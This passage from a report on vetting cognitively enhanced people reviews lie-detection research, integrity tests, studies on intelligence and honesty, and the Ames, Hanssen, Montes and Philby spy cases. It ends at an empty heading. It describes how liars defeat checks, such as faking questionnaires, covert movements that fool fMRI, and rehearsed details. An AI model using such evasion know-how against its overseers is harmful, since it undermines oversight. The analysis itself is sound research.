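*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 studies of this kind, with 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges, who had no training or equipment, were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They believed 61% of the truthful statements and 53% of the lies, so being believed has a likelihood ratio of 61 ÷ 53, or about 1.15. An evaluator who is 90% confident in a candidate, and then believes her in an interview, should end up about 91% confident.

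In the pooled studies, judges who watched silent video did no better than guessing, while those who only read a transcript did better. Seeing the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from 52% to 56%. Speakers who had time to prepare their lies were a little harder to catch. Speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed looked less honest whether or not they were lying, which could hurt a loyal candidate whose career depends on the interview.

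In 19 of the studies, experts such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and job interviewers assessed the same statements as ordinary people and were no more accurate. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe an experiment in which experienced detectives did no better than students but were more confident and more likely to accuse truthful people. In an earlier experiment with the same interviews, people who took a training course became more confident and less accurate. An institution should therefore give little weight to a vetting officer's certainty.

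*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compares two explanations for these poor results. Judges may look for the wrong signs, or liars may give few signs to look for. The evidence better supports the second explanation. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) cites a simulation which found that the published evidence on signs of lying looks as it would if people could not spot lies at all and journals slightly favoured positive results.

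Hartwig and Bond also found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent (a correlation of 0.59). Enhanced people would rarely seem incompetent, so an evaluator who makes this association would tend to believe them more readily than other candidates, whether or not they were honest.

### The presumption of truth

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, has spent more than 30 years studying why liars so often succeed. According to his truth-default theory, people believe what they hear unless something prompts them to doubt it. Levine (2021), *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, gives his favourite example, a research assistant who poses as another volunteer in a psychology experiment. The real volunteers almost never suspect the deception, so their accuracy is near zero. Accuracy in lie-detection experiments is higher, at 54%, partly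 because the researchers have asked volunteers to look for lies. Levine thinks the habit of believing others is good overall, because most communication is honest and checking every remark would take a great deal of time and effort.

Chris Street's rival theory is that people make an informed guess when they have no good clues. On this view, judges believe most speakers because most speakers are honest, and would become more sceptical where lying was common. Levine and Street acknowledge in *Lie–truth judgments* that their theories make many of the same predictions. Neither theory gives much reason to think that suspicion would make an evaluator more accurate. Levine reports that suspicion improves the detection of lies but reduces the recognition of truths, leaving overall accuracy about the same. The research reviewed in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* also found that trusting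 people believe more statements but are no better or worse at telling lies from truths.

Levine attributes the difference between 54% and 50% to a small number of very bad liars who usually give themselves away. As a rough model, suppose that some liars always give themselves away and that judges guess about everybody else, including all the truthful speakers. Judges would then reach 54% on an equal mix of lies and truths if only 16% of the liars were transparent. The other 84% would be believed as often as truthful speakers, a likelihood ratio of 1. An interview would therefore catch only clumsy liars, and a much more intelligent schemer would probably not be one of them.

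Adding interviewers would not help much either. Levine finds that judges tend to agree about how honest a given person seems, even when they are wrong. He calls people "mismatched" if their manner gives the wrong impression, as with smooth liars and awkward honest people. Ten interviewers who meet a smooth liar are likely to make the same mistake. Levine has also found that merely questioning someone makes observers more likely to believe them, but no more accurate.

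### Interviews that make lying harder

An interviewer might be able to make liars give themselves away when they otherwise wouldn't. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* explains that lying can take more mental effort than telling the truth. A liar has to invent a story that fits everything the interviewer knows or may learn, remember it for later interviews, hold back the truth, and watch both her own behaviour and the interviewer's reactions, while a truthful person mostly has to remember what happened. The interviewer can add to this effort, for example by asking for the story in reverse order, asking unexpected questions, or encouraging the person to say more than she intended.

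The evidence for this is disputed. One meta-analysis put accuracy at about 70% for cognitive credibility assessment, the best-known version. Critics re-analysed the same data, found a much smaller advantage, and said the least reliable data had given the strongest support. *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?* (Mac Giolla and Luke, 2020) pooled the experiments again. According to ZME Science's *How to spot a liar*, it covered 23 studies with nearly 3,000 participants, and observers who had not been told what to look for were right 52% of the time.

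Training seems to help people detect lies. Brennen and Magnussen report that trained observers reached 75% accuracy in the best-controlled studies, though they add that the research has design problems and shows signs of publication bias. They also describe an experiment in which eight hours of training raised the accuracy of experienced American police officers from barely above chance to around 90%. Most of the evidence for the method taught in that experiment comes from a single laboratory, and Brennen and Magnussen expect that reasonably sophisticated suspects could defeat it by learning its criteria.

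Many of these experiments also give judges a basis for comparison that an evaluator with one candidate and one statement lacks. A judge who assesses forty statements in a row learns what a long or detailed statement looks like in that set and adjusts accordingly. Brennen and Magnussen suggest counting only each judge's first decision, which might well lower the published figures.

Vetting also includes questions about the future, where the method looks weakest. *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions* found that asking people to describe their intentions in reverse order did not help detect lies and might increase false accusations. It suggests that liars and truth-tellers may find it about equally hard to explain a plan. A loyal recruit asked to describe her next ten years has no memory to draw on, so she has to make up an answer much as a disloyal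 one would.

Other interviewers analyse what the person says without adding any load. In the most widely used method, criteria-based content analysis, assessors look for features thought to be typical of real memories, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Courts in several countries accept it. According to Brennen and Magnussen, on a favourable estimate of the method's accuracy, assessors who want to catch 95% of lies will also reject 75% of true statements. If they want to reject only 1% of true statements, they will catch fewer than 9% of lies.

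The table shows how a favourable verdict would change the confidence of an evaluator who starts out 90% confident. The row for trained observers assumes that they misjudge liars and honest people at the same rate.

| Method | Honest people who pass | Liars who pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 61% | 53% | 1.15 | 91% |
| Content analysis, strict | 25% | 5% | 5 | 98% |
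| Content analysis, lenient | 99% | 91% | 1.09 | 91% |
| Trained observers, interview with added load | 75% | 25% | 3 | 96% |

Strict content analysis gives the best assurance but turns away three honest candidates out of four. All four rows describe liars of ordinary ability.

### Statements that someone can check

Another group of methods depends on facts outside the interview. A suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen has given the police little to check, while one who says she was on the number 25 bus has given them a driver, other passengers and perhaps a camera. The verifiability approach is based on the prediction that liars avoid details that can be checked. In a meta-analysis with 28 comparisons, truth-tellers did give more checkable details, and the difference was moderate. The researchers who developed the approach also expected liars to give more uncheckable details, but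 they did not. Brennen and Magnussen think it is too early to use the method in real cases, because most of the studies are small, nobody has tested it in the field, and its originators co-wrote many of the studies with the largest effects.

Counting checkable details also doesn't verify them. A liar who knew about the method could ride the bus in the morning and describe that journey accurately when asked about the afternoon. She would have much less influence over what the camera recorded.

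Brennen and Magnussen therefore recommend comparing statements with evidence, in an order that makes it hard for interviewees to adapt their story. The interviewer first asks for a free account without revealing what the police know, then introduces the evidence late and a little at a time. BBC Science Focus' *How to actually catch a liar* describes a version developed by two psychologists, Luke and Granhag. The interviewer presents evidence that contradicts the account, without making an accusation, and watches whether the story changes to fit.

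The order matters because a liar who knew what evidence the interviewer held could tell a story consistent with it. If she has to commit to a story first, she must guess, and every wrong guess leaves a contradiction. Freivalds' test of a matrix product uses the same order, with the stranger handing over the answer before the checker flips the coins. This fits Levine's research on daily life, which found that people discover most lies afterwards, through evidence or a confession, and very few by watching the liar.

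### Questionnaires about honesty

Employers have long used written tests to predict theft and other misconduct. Overt integrity tests ask directly about attitudes to dishonesty and past wrongdoing, while others ask about broader traits such as self-control and conscientiousness. Van Iddekinge and colleagues pooled the research in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (2012) and found a correlation of 0.32 between test scores and misconduct at work. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, but only 0.15 when researchers relied on employers' records.

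People who answer a test frankly probably also confess frankly in a survey, which would inflate the 0.42 correlation. Employers' records omit any misconduct that employees managed to hide, which would lower the 0.15 correlation. Suppose that one applicant in ten would commit serious misconduct, and that the employer rejects the lowest-scoring tenth. If scores and misconduct follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 15% of the rejected applicants would have committed serious misconduct at a correlation of 0.15, and about 28% at 0.42. Both are better than the 10% expected from rejecting applicants at random, but either test would be a poor basis for trusting someone with a dangerous project.

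Applicants can also give the answers the employer wants. Viswesvaran and Ones (1999), in *Meta-Analyses of Fakability Estimates*, found that people told to make a good impression could raise their scores on personality tests by about half a standard deviation or more. If every applicant did this, a cut-off that used to exclude 10% of them would exclude only about 4%. In *The "g" in Faking* (2018), Geiger and colleagues found that people with higher general mental ability were better at producing the personality profile that a job called for. This is to be expected, because the task is to work out what the employer wants and answer accordingly. There is no interviewer to convince, no sweating to control and no story to remember, so an enhanced person would probably find a questionnaire the easiest of all these tests to fake.

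### Psychopathic offenders and parole

Psychopathic prisoners are the best-known real case of skilled impression management. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, manipulation and lack of remorse. Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) studied the files of 310 men in Canadian federal prisons. Those who scored high on psychopathy had committed more crimes than the others, yet they were about two and a half times as likely to win early release. They also did worse after release.

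The study by Porter and colleagues is unusually relevant because the stakes were real and the decision-makers did the job for a living. Access to the men's criminal records did not protect them. A likely explanation is that the men performed well in interviews and prison programmes, and the boards gave this too much weight. The study could not prove this from files, since boards may have had other reasons for their decisions. It also measured psychopathy, not intelligence, and a very intelligent person need not be charming or want to deceive anyone. Still, it suggests that institutions should decide how much weight to give the written record before anyone meets the candidate.

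### Brain scanners and algorithms

Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are working hard. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* reports that scans suggest lying engages areas associated with mental demand, particularly in the frontal lobe. Scanning is therefore mostly another way to measure effort, and someone who lies easily may show less of it.

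Examinees can also disturb the measurement. In *Lying in the scanner*, Ganis and colleagues (2011) asked volunteers to deny recognising their own date of birth when it appeared among other dates. Brain scans identified all the liars. The volunteers then learned to make tiny, hidden movements of a finger or toe when certain other dates appeared, which gave those dates a meaning too. The scans then identified only a third of the liars. The trick was simple and required no special talent. In 2003, the National Research Council thought brain measurements had good potential in theory, but it found no method that outperformed the polygraph. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) cite a review that still found no physiological or brain-based method with reliable and valid results.

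Software can look for patterns that people miss. Researchers have tried analysing mouse movements, keystrokes, eye movements and, more recently, the words people use. Loconte and colleagues (2023), in *Verbal lie detection using Large Language Models*, trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It classified about 79% of new statements correctly when trained on all three kinds, but did little better than guessing when trained on two kinds and tested on the third. The researchers also found that features of language linked to mental load may have influenced its predictions.

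General-purpose models without such training have the same problem. In *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) asked AI models to judge whether people in recorded interviews were lying. In one setting, the models recognised about 86% of the lies but only about 20% of the truths. They judged most speakers to be lying, whereas people tend to believe what they are told. On an equal mix of lies and truths, the models' accuracy would be 53%, almost the same as people's.

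A higher figure may result from how the developers tested the system. For example, fifty people might each provide ten recordings, with each person either lying in all ten or telling the truth in all ten. If the developers set aside a random tenth of the recordings for testing, almost every test recording will come from someone the system has already heard. The system could then score well by recognising voices, without having learned anything about lying. A fair test uses only people the system has not heard before, and ideally new topics as well. Even that is not enough for evaluating enhanced people, because the system will have learned from liars of ordinary ability.

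More capable AI may detect lies better, but a system that studies only words, voice and movements can never beat guessing against a perfect imitator. A system that compares each statement with travel records, accounts and laboratory logs doesn't have this limit. Brennen and Magnussen think that if anything ever replaces the careful use of evidence in interviews, it will probably be highly efficient automated systems.

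Such systems would also change how people treat one another. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* points out that people typically refrain from accusing others of dishonesty, partly because they know how bad they are at detecting it. An evaluator who can cite a machine's result could lose that restraint long before the machine is accurate enough to justify an accusation.

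### Effort and outside facts

Interviews that add mental load, brain scans and much of the automated analysis assume that lying is harder than telling the truth. A simple model with invented units shows what happens to these methods when the liar becomes more able. Suppose a person can handle ten units of mental work at once, and telling the truth in an interview takes four while lying takes eight. Neither the truth-teller nor the liar is overloaded. If the interviewer adds a task that takes four more, the truth-teller needs eight and copes, while the liar needs twelve and stumbles. A liar who could handle twelve units would also cope, so the added task would not expose the lie.

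If the person's capacity rises to fifteen units, the liar can handle the extra task, and the interview reveals nothing. The interviewer could then set a harder task that takes eight units. The liar would need sixteen units in total and be overloaded again, while the truth-teller would need only twelve. So the method can still work on people with greater capacity, as long as the interviewer knows how much they can handle. But a schemer would have an obvious reason to hide their capacity by doing badly on the tests that measure it.

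Skill at lying is a more serious problem than capacity. In the example, any added task of more than seven and up to eleven units separates the liar from the truth-teller. If practice or talent reduces the effort of lying from eight units to five, only tasks of more than ten and up to eleven will do so. That range is a quarter as wide, and a task slightly too hard would make honest people fail. If lying became as easy as telling the truth, no added task would separate the two. In *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars*, Walczyk, Igou and colleagues (2013) judged proposed methods partly by how well they resist rehearsal, which is how ordinary people make lying easier.

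Checking facts works differently. Suppose an investigator checks ten details of a false story, and each check has an independent 20% chance of exposing a contradiction. The liar gets through all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. A more intelligent liar chooses details more carefully and might reduce the chance of exposure to 5% per check, which raises her chance of getting through to 0.95^10, or about 60%. The investigator can bring that back down to about 10% by checking 44 details instead of ten. This takes more time and staff, but the staff don't have to be more intelligent.

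The liar may still avoid detection by keeping to a short story with few details, or by lying only about things that leave no trace. She may also be able to alter the records, and an enhanced insider might do that well. The largest gap is that many of the claims an evaluator cares about, such as "I will still be loyal in ten years", can't be checked against any record.

### A test on very able liars

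Researchers could find out now whether ability affects the two kinds of method differently. They would first measure volunteers' intelligence and have each volunteer tell a large panel one true and one false story. From these volunteers they would choose an ordinary group and a group of very able liars, who were both highly intelligent and widely believed when lying. Then they would send each person chosen on a real errand that left receipts, door logs and witnesses. Half would have to describe it truthfully and half would have to hide part of it, with weeks to prepare and a large prize for being believed.

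Each volunteer would then face either an interview with added cognitive load or one built around evidence, assigned at random. The interviewers would see some of the records, and the volunteers would not know which. Each interviewer would make only one decision, to keep them from learning across cases.

Suppose both methods catch 70% of ordinary liars. If effort is what matters, the load interview might catch only 50% of able liars, while the evidence interview would still catch 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 175 liars in each of the four combinations of group and method, and as many truth-tellers, for a total of 1,400 people. Half of them would have to be exceptionally able. Only about one person in 740 has an IQ of 145 or more, so the researchers would have to recruit through universities and competitions rather than from the general public.

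If the load interview caught able and ordinary liars equally often, the argument about effort would be wrong, at least within the natural range of ability, and interviews would deserve more trust than this report gives them. If the evidence interview lost as much accuracy as the load interview, evaluators could no longer rely on the interview method that now seems most likely to work across a large gap in intelligence. They would then have to rely much more on limiting what an enhanced person could do.

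## Whether more intelligent people lie better or lie less

Enhanced people may be better at lying without wanting to lie more often. Intelligence could even increase people's skill at lying while making them less willing to do it. Psychologists and economists have studied both skill and willingness, but only within the ordinary range of ability and usually with a few hundred volunteers at most.

### Skill at lying

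The most direct evidence on skill at lying comes from a Warsaw experiment reported in *Are Intelligent People Better Liars?* (Sarzyńska-Wawer, Hanusz and colleagues, 2023). Each of the 400 adult participants was given topics on which they held a firm opinion. They argued for their real view and for the opposite one, both aloud without preparation and in writing, so each produced two true statements and two false ones. Three people read each statement, or a transcript of it, and judged whether it was true. The participants also took tests of fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar patterns), verbal fluency, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks.

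Only fluid intelligence helped. It explained about 3% of the differences in how believable the spoken lies were (a correlation of about 0.17). It made no measurable difference to the written lies, which Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues think is because writers had time to plan and revise. A candidate for a sensitive post usually has weeks to prepare, so among people of ordinary ability, cleverer liars may have little advantage on predictable interview questions. Their advantage should be larger on questions they couldn't have rehearsed, and asking such questions is one of the main techniques for catching liars.

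The readers, who saw only the text, tended to believe statements that were longer, more abstract and more complex. An enhanced person could probably write like that with little effort, whether or not she was telling the truth.

Two smaller studies found no link. One, by Michels and two co-authors and cited by Sarzyńska-Wawer and colleagues, had 55 participants. In the other, *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012), 51 adults sat in small circles and took turns defending an opinion for about 20 seconds while the rest guessed whether the speaker meant it. The most believable speaker and the best judge each won £50. IQ correlated by less than 0.184 with every measure of lying and of catching lies, but only 31 people had taken the IQ test. If the true correlation were 0.17, a study with 31 people would fail to detect it about 85% of the time, and one with 55 people about 75% of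 the time. The three results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the link is weak or absent in the ordinary range of intelligence.

Wright and colleagues found that the people whose lies were hardest to spot were also better at spotting other people's (a correlation of 0.35). *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated the game with 75 new players and found a stronger correlation of 0.47. An institution that chose its best lie detectors as vetters would therefore tend to choose good liars, which is a reason to vet them too.

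In the second game, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism gave players no advantage, but players who thought lying more acceptable were somewhat harder to catch (a correlation of 0.25). The experimenters interpret this as a sign that practice makes people better at deceiving. If so, an enhanced person who had seldom lied might be a mediocre liar at first, though she might also need less practice than others.

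Players in these games were told to lie about their opinions and had little to lose. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, defend such experiments, citing research in which judges were equally accurate whether or not the liars had permission to lie. They also point out that people who can choose when to lie may pick subjects on which they feel confident. A schemer would have that choice, and could also arrange her affairs so that she rarely had to say anything false. Such planning probably depends on intelligence more than 20 seconds of improvised talk does, so laboratory games may understate how much intelligence helps people deceive.

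A better liar would gain little against an interviewer with no special method, though. Bond and DePaulo found that untrained judges believe lies almost as often as truths, so someone whose lies were indistinguishable from honest statements would be believed only about eight percentage points more often than a typical liar. Greater skill would do more damage to methods that currently catch a good share of liars, and to questionnaires, which abler applicants already fake better.

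Turpin and colleagues (2021) found that more intelligent participants were better at bluffing their way through an explanation but less inclined to do it.

### Cheating with a die

Economists can measure dishonesty in a group without identifying individual liars by rewarding people according to something only they can see. In *Clever Enough to Tell the Truth*, Ruffle and Tobol (2016) had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number. Each point reported let a soldier leave the base half an hour earlier on Thursday. Honest reports of a fair die average 3.5. Soldiers who had scored below 52, the threshold for officer training, on the army's entrance assessment reported an average of 4.21, while those who had scored 52 or more reported an average of 3.5.

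The entrance score combines reasoning tests with school record and, for men, an interview. To isolate ability, Ruffle and Tobol repeated the experiment with 156 civilians. They paid the civilians in cash and gave them a 12-question test of pattern reasoning.

| Correct answers out of 12 | People | Average reported roll | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 40 | 4.98 | 47.5% |
| 10 | 28 | 4.50 | 21.4% |
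| 11 | 43 | 3.65 | 11.6% |
| 12 | 45 | 3.78 | 11.1% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | | 3.5 | 16.7% |

This is a large effect for a test that takes a few minutes. Questions that asked people how honest they were predicted nothing.

Oddly, the most able civilians (bottom of the last column) reported fewer sixes than a fair die should produce. That could be chance in such a small group, but the high-scoring soldiers also reported too few, with 25 sixes in 206 rolls when about 34 would be expected. Ruffle and Tobol suggest that soldiers worried about what their comrades would think if they left three hours early. Perhaps some of the able soldiers who rolled a six reported a lower number to avoid looking like cheats. They would then have lied in order to seem honest, and an evaluator would have judged their results favorably.

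Ruffle and Tobol offer several explanations for the main result. The reward for cheating is obvious, but the downsides, such as being caught on a hidden camera or having to think of oneself as a cheat, take some thought, so more intelligent people may weigh them more fully. They may also realise sooner that the die roll is a test of honesty and decide to follow the rule. If this second explanation is right, the experiment mostly shows that intelligent people behave well when they know what is being tested, which an intelligent schemer would also do.

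They add two caveats that matter a great deal for enhanced people. When the disadvantages of lying are obvious and the benefits are hidden, more intelligent people might be the ones who notice the benefits. More intelligent people also tend to rise to positions where they could steal more.

### Deceiving a date

*More intelligent extraverts are more likely to deceive* (Sarzyńska, Falkiewicz and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments that point the other way. Volunteers first gave their real views on subjects such as religion. Later, in a brain scanner, they answered questions from eight imaginary speed-dates, whose own views soon became clear from their reactions. The volunteers could answer truthfully or pretend to agree, and were told that either approach might win a date. In a separate experiment, volunteers played a spy game in a Warsaw park and were then interrogated about it. They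 earned about €60 for concealing the details and about €3 for full honesty.

Across the 102 people with complete data, those with higher reasoning scores were more likely to choose deception as their main strategy. If an average scorer has a 50% chance of choosing it, someone one standard deviation higher has a 65% chance, and someone two standard deviations higher has a 78% chance. The effect was strong among extraverts and slight among introverts. One standard deviation of agreeableness had about as large an effect in the opposite direction.

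The volunteers knew that lying was allowed, and may have treated flattering an imaginary date as a move in a game. A soldier in Ruffle and Tobol's experiment who misreported a die roll was cheating his commander, which could explain why the results differ. In both experiments, the more intelligent people may have been better at working out what the situation called for. This is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. But if it's right, intelligence mainly helps people adapt their behavior to a test, and we can't learn much from either result about how they behave when they aren't being tested.

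### Cheating at school

There is much more data on students. *Individual differences and counterproductive academic behaviors in high school* (Cuadrado, Salgado and Moscoso, 2020) summarises the meta-analyses. One pooled 22 results and found a correlation of −0.21 between cheating and intelligence. Another, on academic misconduct more broadly, found −0.19. The second correlation depended heavily on the intelligence test used. It was −0.31 for tests of general mental ability but 0.04 for tests of fluid intelligence, the kind of reasoning that predicted honesty in Ruffle and Tobol's civilians and deception in the speed-dating experiments.

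Character was more closely related to misconduct than ability was. In the same three researchers' survey of Spanish pupils, conscientiousness had a correlation of −0.55 with misconduct. *Personality, attitude, and demographic correlates of academic dishonesty* (2020), a meta-analysis of college students, found the largest effects for impulsivity, morality and a tendency to excuse bad behaviour. The Spanish survey relied on what pupils admitted, and more intelligent pupils who cheated may have been more careful about what they admitted.

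Ruffle and Tobol quote a much larger figure from the 1920s, when Hartshorne and May observed more than 10,000 children for cheating, lying and stealing. Their best estimate of the correlation between intelligence and deception was between −0.50 and −0.60. Results from modern experiments with adults differ even in direction. *Experimental evidence of the effect of financial incentives and detection on dishonesty* cites three studies in which people of higher ability cheated more: a laboratory tournament with audits, a real undergraduate psychology exam and a classroom trivia quiz. Ruffle and Tobol cite another experiment with the same result and one that found no relationship.

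### Why intelligence might make people more honest

Cuadrado and colleagues suggest that able students cheat less because they can get good marks without it. An enhanced person would likewise have little need to lie about her qualifications or inflate her expenses. But this explanation wouldn't apply if she wanted something that ability can't earn honestly, such as sole control of a powerful technology.

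A second explanation is that honesty is more rewarding in the long run and more intelligent people care more about the long run. Ruffle and Tobol cite several studies that link higher cognitive ability with patience. Suppose a lie would gain someone $100,000 today but, if discovered, would end a relationship worth $10,000 a year. If she values next year's money at 80% of this year's, the future of the relationship is worth $40,000 to her (10,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2), so she lies. At 95%, it is worth $190,000, and she stays honest if she expects the lie to be discovered.

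However, intelligence may also lower the chance of discovery, as with the researcher in the $20 million post. In this example, lying benefits even the patient person once that chance falls below about 53% (100 ÷ 190). Enhancement would probably change both patience and the chance of discovery, and nobody knows which would change faster.

According to *Intuitive or deliberative dishonesty*, psychologists who hold the "grace" theory think that honesty is automatic and that people need mental control to lie for profit, while those who hold the "will" theory think the temptation to cheat is automatic. Spare mental capacity would make lying easier if the grace theory is right, and temptation easier to resist if the will theory is right. In Reis, Pfister and Foerster's *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), people who had to memorise strings of letters while reporting die rolls lied less in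 two of three experiments, which favours the grace theory. Ruffle and Tobol cite an experiment in which people lied more under time pressure, which favours the will theory.

### Beyond the tested range

An average person who gained 50 points would have an IQ of 150, which about one person in 2,300 reaches. A random sample of 400 people has roughly a 16% chance of including anyone with an IQ that high. Someone who started at 145 and gained the same amount would reach 195. On a bell curve, one person in eight billion would score that high, or about one person now alive.

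Extending the straight lines from these experiments gives contradictory answers. Each extra point on the army's assessment lowered the reported die roll by 0.13. A soldier three standard deviations above the average of 51.1 would score 58.6, above the maximum of 56. The line predicts that he would report an average roll of 2.9, which means he would routinely under-report his rolls and lose leave. The speed-dating model, extended just as far, predicts that 87% of such people would choose to deceive.

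At least the first trend must level off or reverse somewhere, and it may do so within the existing data. Among the soldiers, reports stopped falling at a score of 54 and then rose slightly. Among the civilians, those with a perfect score on the reasoning test were no more honest than those who missed one question. Nearly three in ten civilians had a perfect score, so the test could not distinguish the bright from the exceptional, the group an evaluator would most like to know about.

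A small correlation between intelligence and readiness to betray becomes important at very high levels of intelligence. Suppose that this readiness follows a bell curve, that the 1% of the population most ready to betray an employer would do so, and that the correlation is either 0.2 or −0.2. The table shows the share of people at each intelligence level who would betray an employer.

| Correlation of intelligence with readiness to betray | IQ 100 | IQ 130 | IQ 150 |
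|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| +0.2 | 0.9% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

The top and bottom rows are identical at IQ 100 but differ by a factor of about forty at IQ 150. The school studies suggest the top row, and the speed-dating experiments suggest the bottom one. The published correlations are too inconsistent to rule out either outcome, so an evaluator can't get a starting probability for an enhanced person from this evidence.

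Even the difference in honesty in the top row might not help an institution much. That row implies 27 traitors among 10,000 people of IQ 130, compared with 88 among 10,000 of average intelligence. If vetting lets through 20% of ordinary traitors and 65% of the cleverer ones, about 18 get through in each group, because the cleverer traitors' skill at evading detection cancels their group's greater honesty.

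The table also describes people who were born with their intelligence. Some families may encourage both study and honesty, which would make the two correlate even if neither affected the other. In that case, raising someone's intelligence alone would not change their honesty, and the middle row would apply. Ruffle and Tobol found that income and parents' education did not explain their result, which is some evidence against this explanation, but their civilian sample was small.

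Averages are also a poor guide to a single candidate. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that about 5% of people tell half of all lies. If intelligence made the other 95% slightly more honest but did not change the worst liars, the average would still improve.

### What researchers could measure

The most useful comparison would be between siblings, because they share a home and chance decides which of their parents' genetic variants each one inherits. Researchers could check whether the sibling with the higher polygenic score for intelligence reports lower die rolls or has a cleaner record at work. Clinics that select embryos use the same scores, so this would come close to measuring how such selection affects honesty. The study would need many thousands of pairs because the differences between siblings are small and the scores are imprecise.

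Researchers could also repeat the die-roll experiment with people at the top of the range and a reasoning test hard enough to separate them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 in the average report between a moderately able group and an exceptional one, they would need about 450 people in each. They should run three versions:

- In the ordinary version, anyone can see that the experiment is about honesty.
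- In the disguised version, the chance to cheat arises during some unrelated paid task, such as reporting one's own hours.
- In the hidden version, the payment system contains a loophole that only a careful person would notice.

If exceptional people were honest in the ordinary version and dishonest in the other two, their good results in earlier experiments would reflect an ability to recognise tests. If they were honest in all three, the optimists would have much better evidence than they have now.

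Real temptations are larger than anything an experimenter can offer. Countries that test the reasoning of every conscript could compare those scores with later convictions for fraud or embezzlement, but convictions cover only people who were caught, and more intelligent offenders may be caught less often. Random tax audits could provide a fairer measure because they include people who raised no suspicion. Unusually clever evaders might still fool the auditors, so even audit results would probably make the most intelligent people look somewhat more honest than they are.

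## How spies passed security vetting in the Cold War

Cold War spy cases are the nearest thing to a real trial of the methods an institution would use on enhanced people. A spy inside an intelligence agency risks prison and has to lie for years to colleagues whose job is to catch spies, whereas people who lie in laboratory experiments have little to lose. Intelligence agencies also vet their staff more than almost any other employer, and governments have held detailed inquiries into the agencies' worst failures.

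### The checks they passed

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to the KGB, the Soviet security service, from April 1985 until the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The CIA lost almost all its Soviet agents, and the Soviet authorities executed ten of them. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), Ames passed a polygraph test and a background investigation when he joined in 1962. He took polygraph tests again in 1986 and 1991, while he was spying. Both times he showed signs of deception on a question about dealings with foreigners, but the CIA passed him after further questioning. When the FBI examined the 1986 charts seven years later, it thought the examiner had never resolved his reaction to that question, and it saw other reactions to questions about disclosing secrets.

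The 1991 background investigation of Aldrich Ames was thorough. His colleagues told investigators that he left his safe open, lived beyond his salary and had paid cash for a house worth more than $500,000. One said he would not be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back when pressed. The security officer who assessed the findings saw no sign of espionage in them. The findings reached the Office of Security on the day Ames took his polygraph test, so the examiner questioned him without having read them.

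The FBI checked Robert Hanssen far less. He joined in 1976 and spied for Soviet and then Russian intelligence in three periods between November 1979 and February 2001. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) reports that the Bureau never gave him a polygraph test or asked him to disclose his finances, and reinvestigated his background only once in 25 years. The investigators spoke mainly to references he had supplied, had no access to his personnel file and did not interview him. After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but the Bureau's leaders refused, largely because they feared false positives. Hanssen's colleagues saw a devout Catholic with six children who attended mass every day and spoke against communism, and he did not fit their idea of a Soviet spy.

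Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for more than 16 years without taking significant payment. The Defense Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter, Detect and Investigate* (2005) describes the checks she passed. In 1980 people who knew her told the FBI that she was loyal and very moral. This may have been true then, since she did not meet a Cuban intelligence officer until 1984. Before investigators checked her again in 1986, an official had suggested that she was disloyal because she opposed American policy in Nicaragua. She replied, correctly, that citizens were free to criticise their government. In 1991 she admitted giving false information on her job application. A reviewer noted that she seemed to twist the truth to suit her needs and that her honesty was still some cause for concern, but the agency renewed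 her access because the deception was six years old. She later passed a polygraph test.

Kim Philby, the best-known British case, went through much less formal vetting. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, and he joined MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, in 1940, partly because a senior officer knew his family. He became head of the section that worked against Soviet spies even though his first wife was an Austrian communist. In 1945 a Soviet official in Istanbul offered to name Soviet agents in Britain, including one who ran a counter-espionage section. MI6 gave the case to Philby, and the Soviet authorities took the official back to Moscow before he could defect. Philby came under serious suspicion in 1951, when two fellow spies fled, and MI6 made him resign. He did not confess, and in 1955 the foreign secretary told Parliament that he had no reason to believe Philby was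 a traitor.

Karl Koecher, a Czechoslovak intelligence officer, moved to the United States in 1965 posing as a refugee from communism. He became a citizen, passed a CIA polygraph test and started work for the agency as a translator in 1973. Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer who defected in 1987, revealed that almost all the agents the CIA thought it had recruited in Cuba, several dozen people, were working for Havana. Some had passed the CIA's polygraph tests.

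Such cases continued after the Cold War. Victor Manuel Rocha joined the State Department in 1981, held posts that required high-level clearances and served as ambassador to Bolivia. In December 2023 American prosecutors charged him with having secretly worked for Cuba since 1981, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

### Warnings that went nowhere

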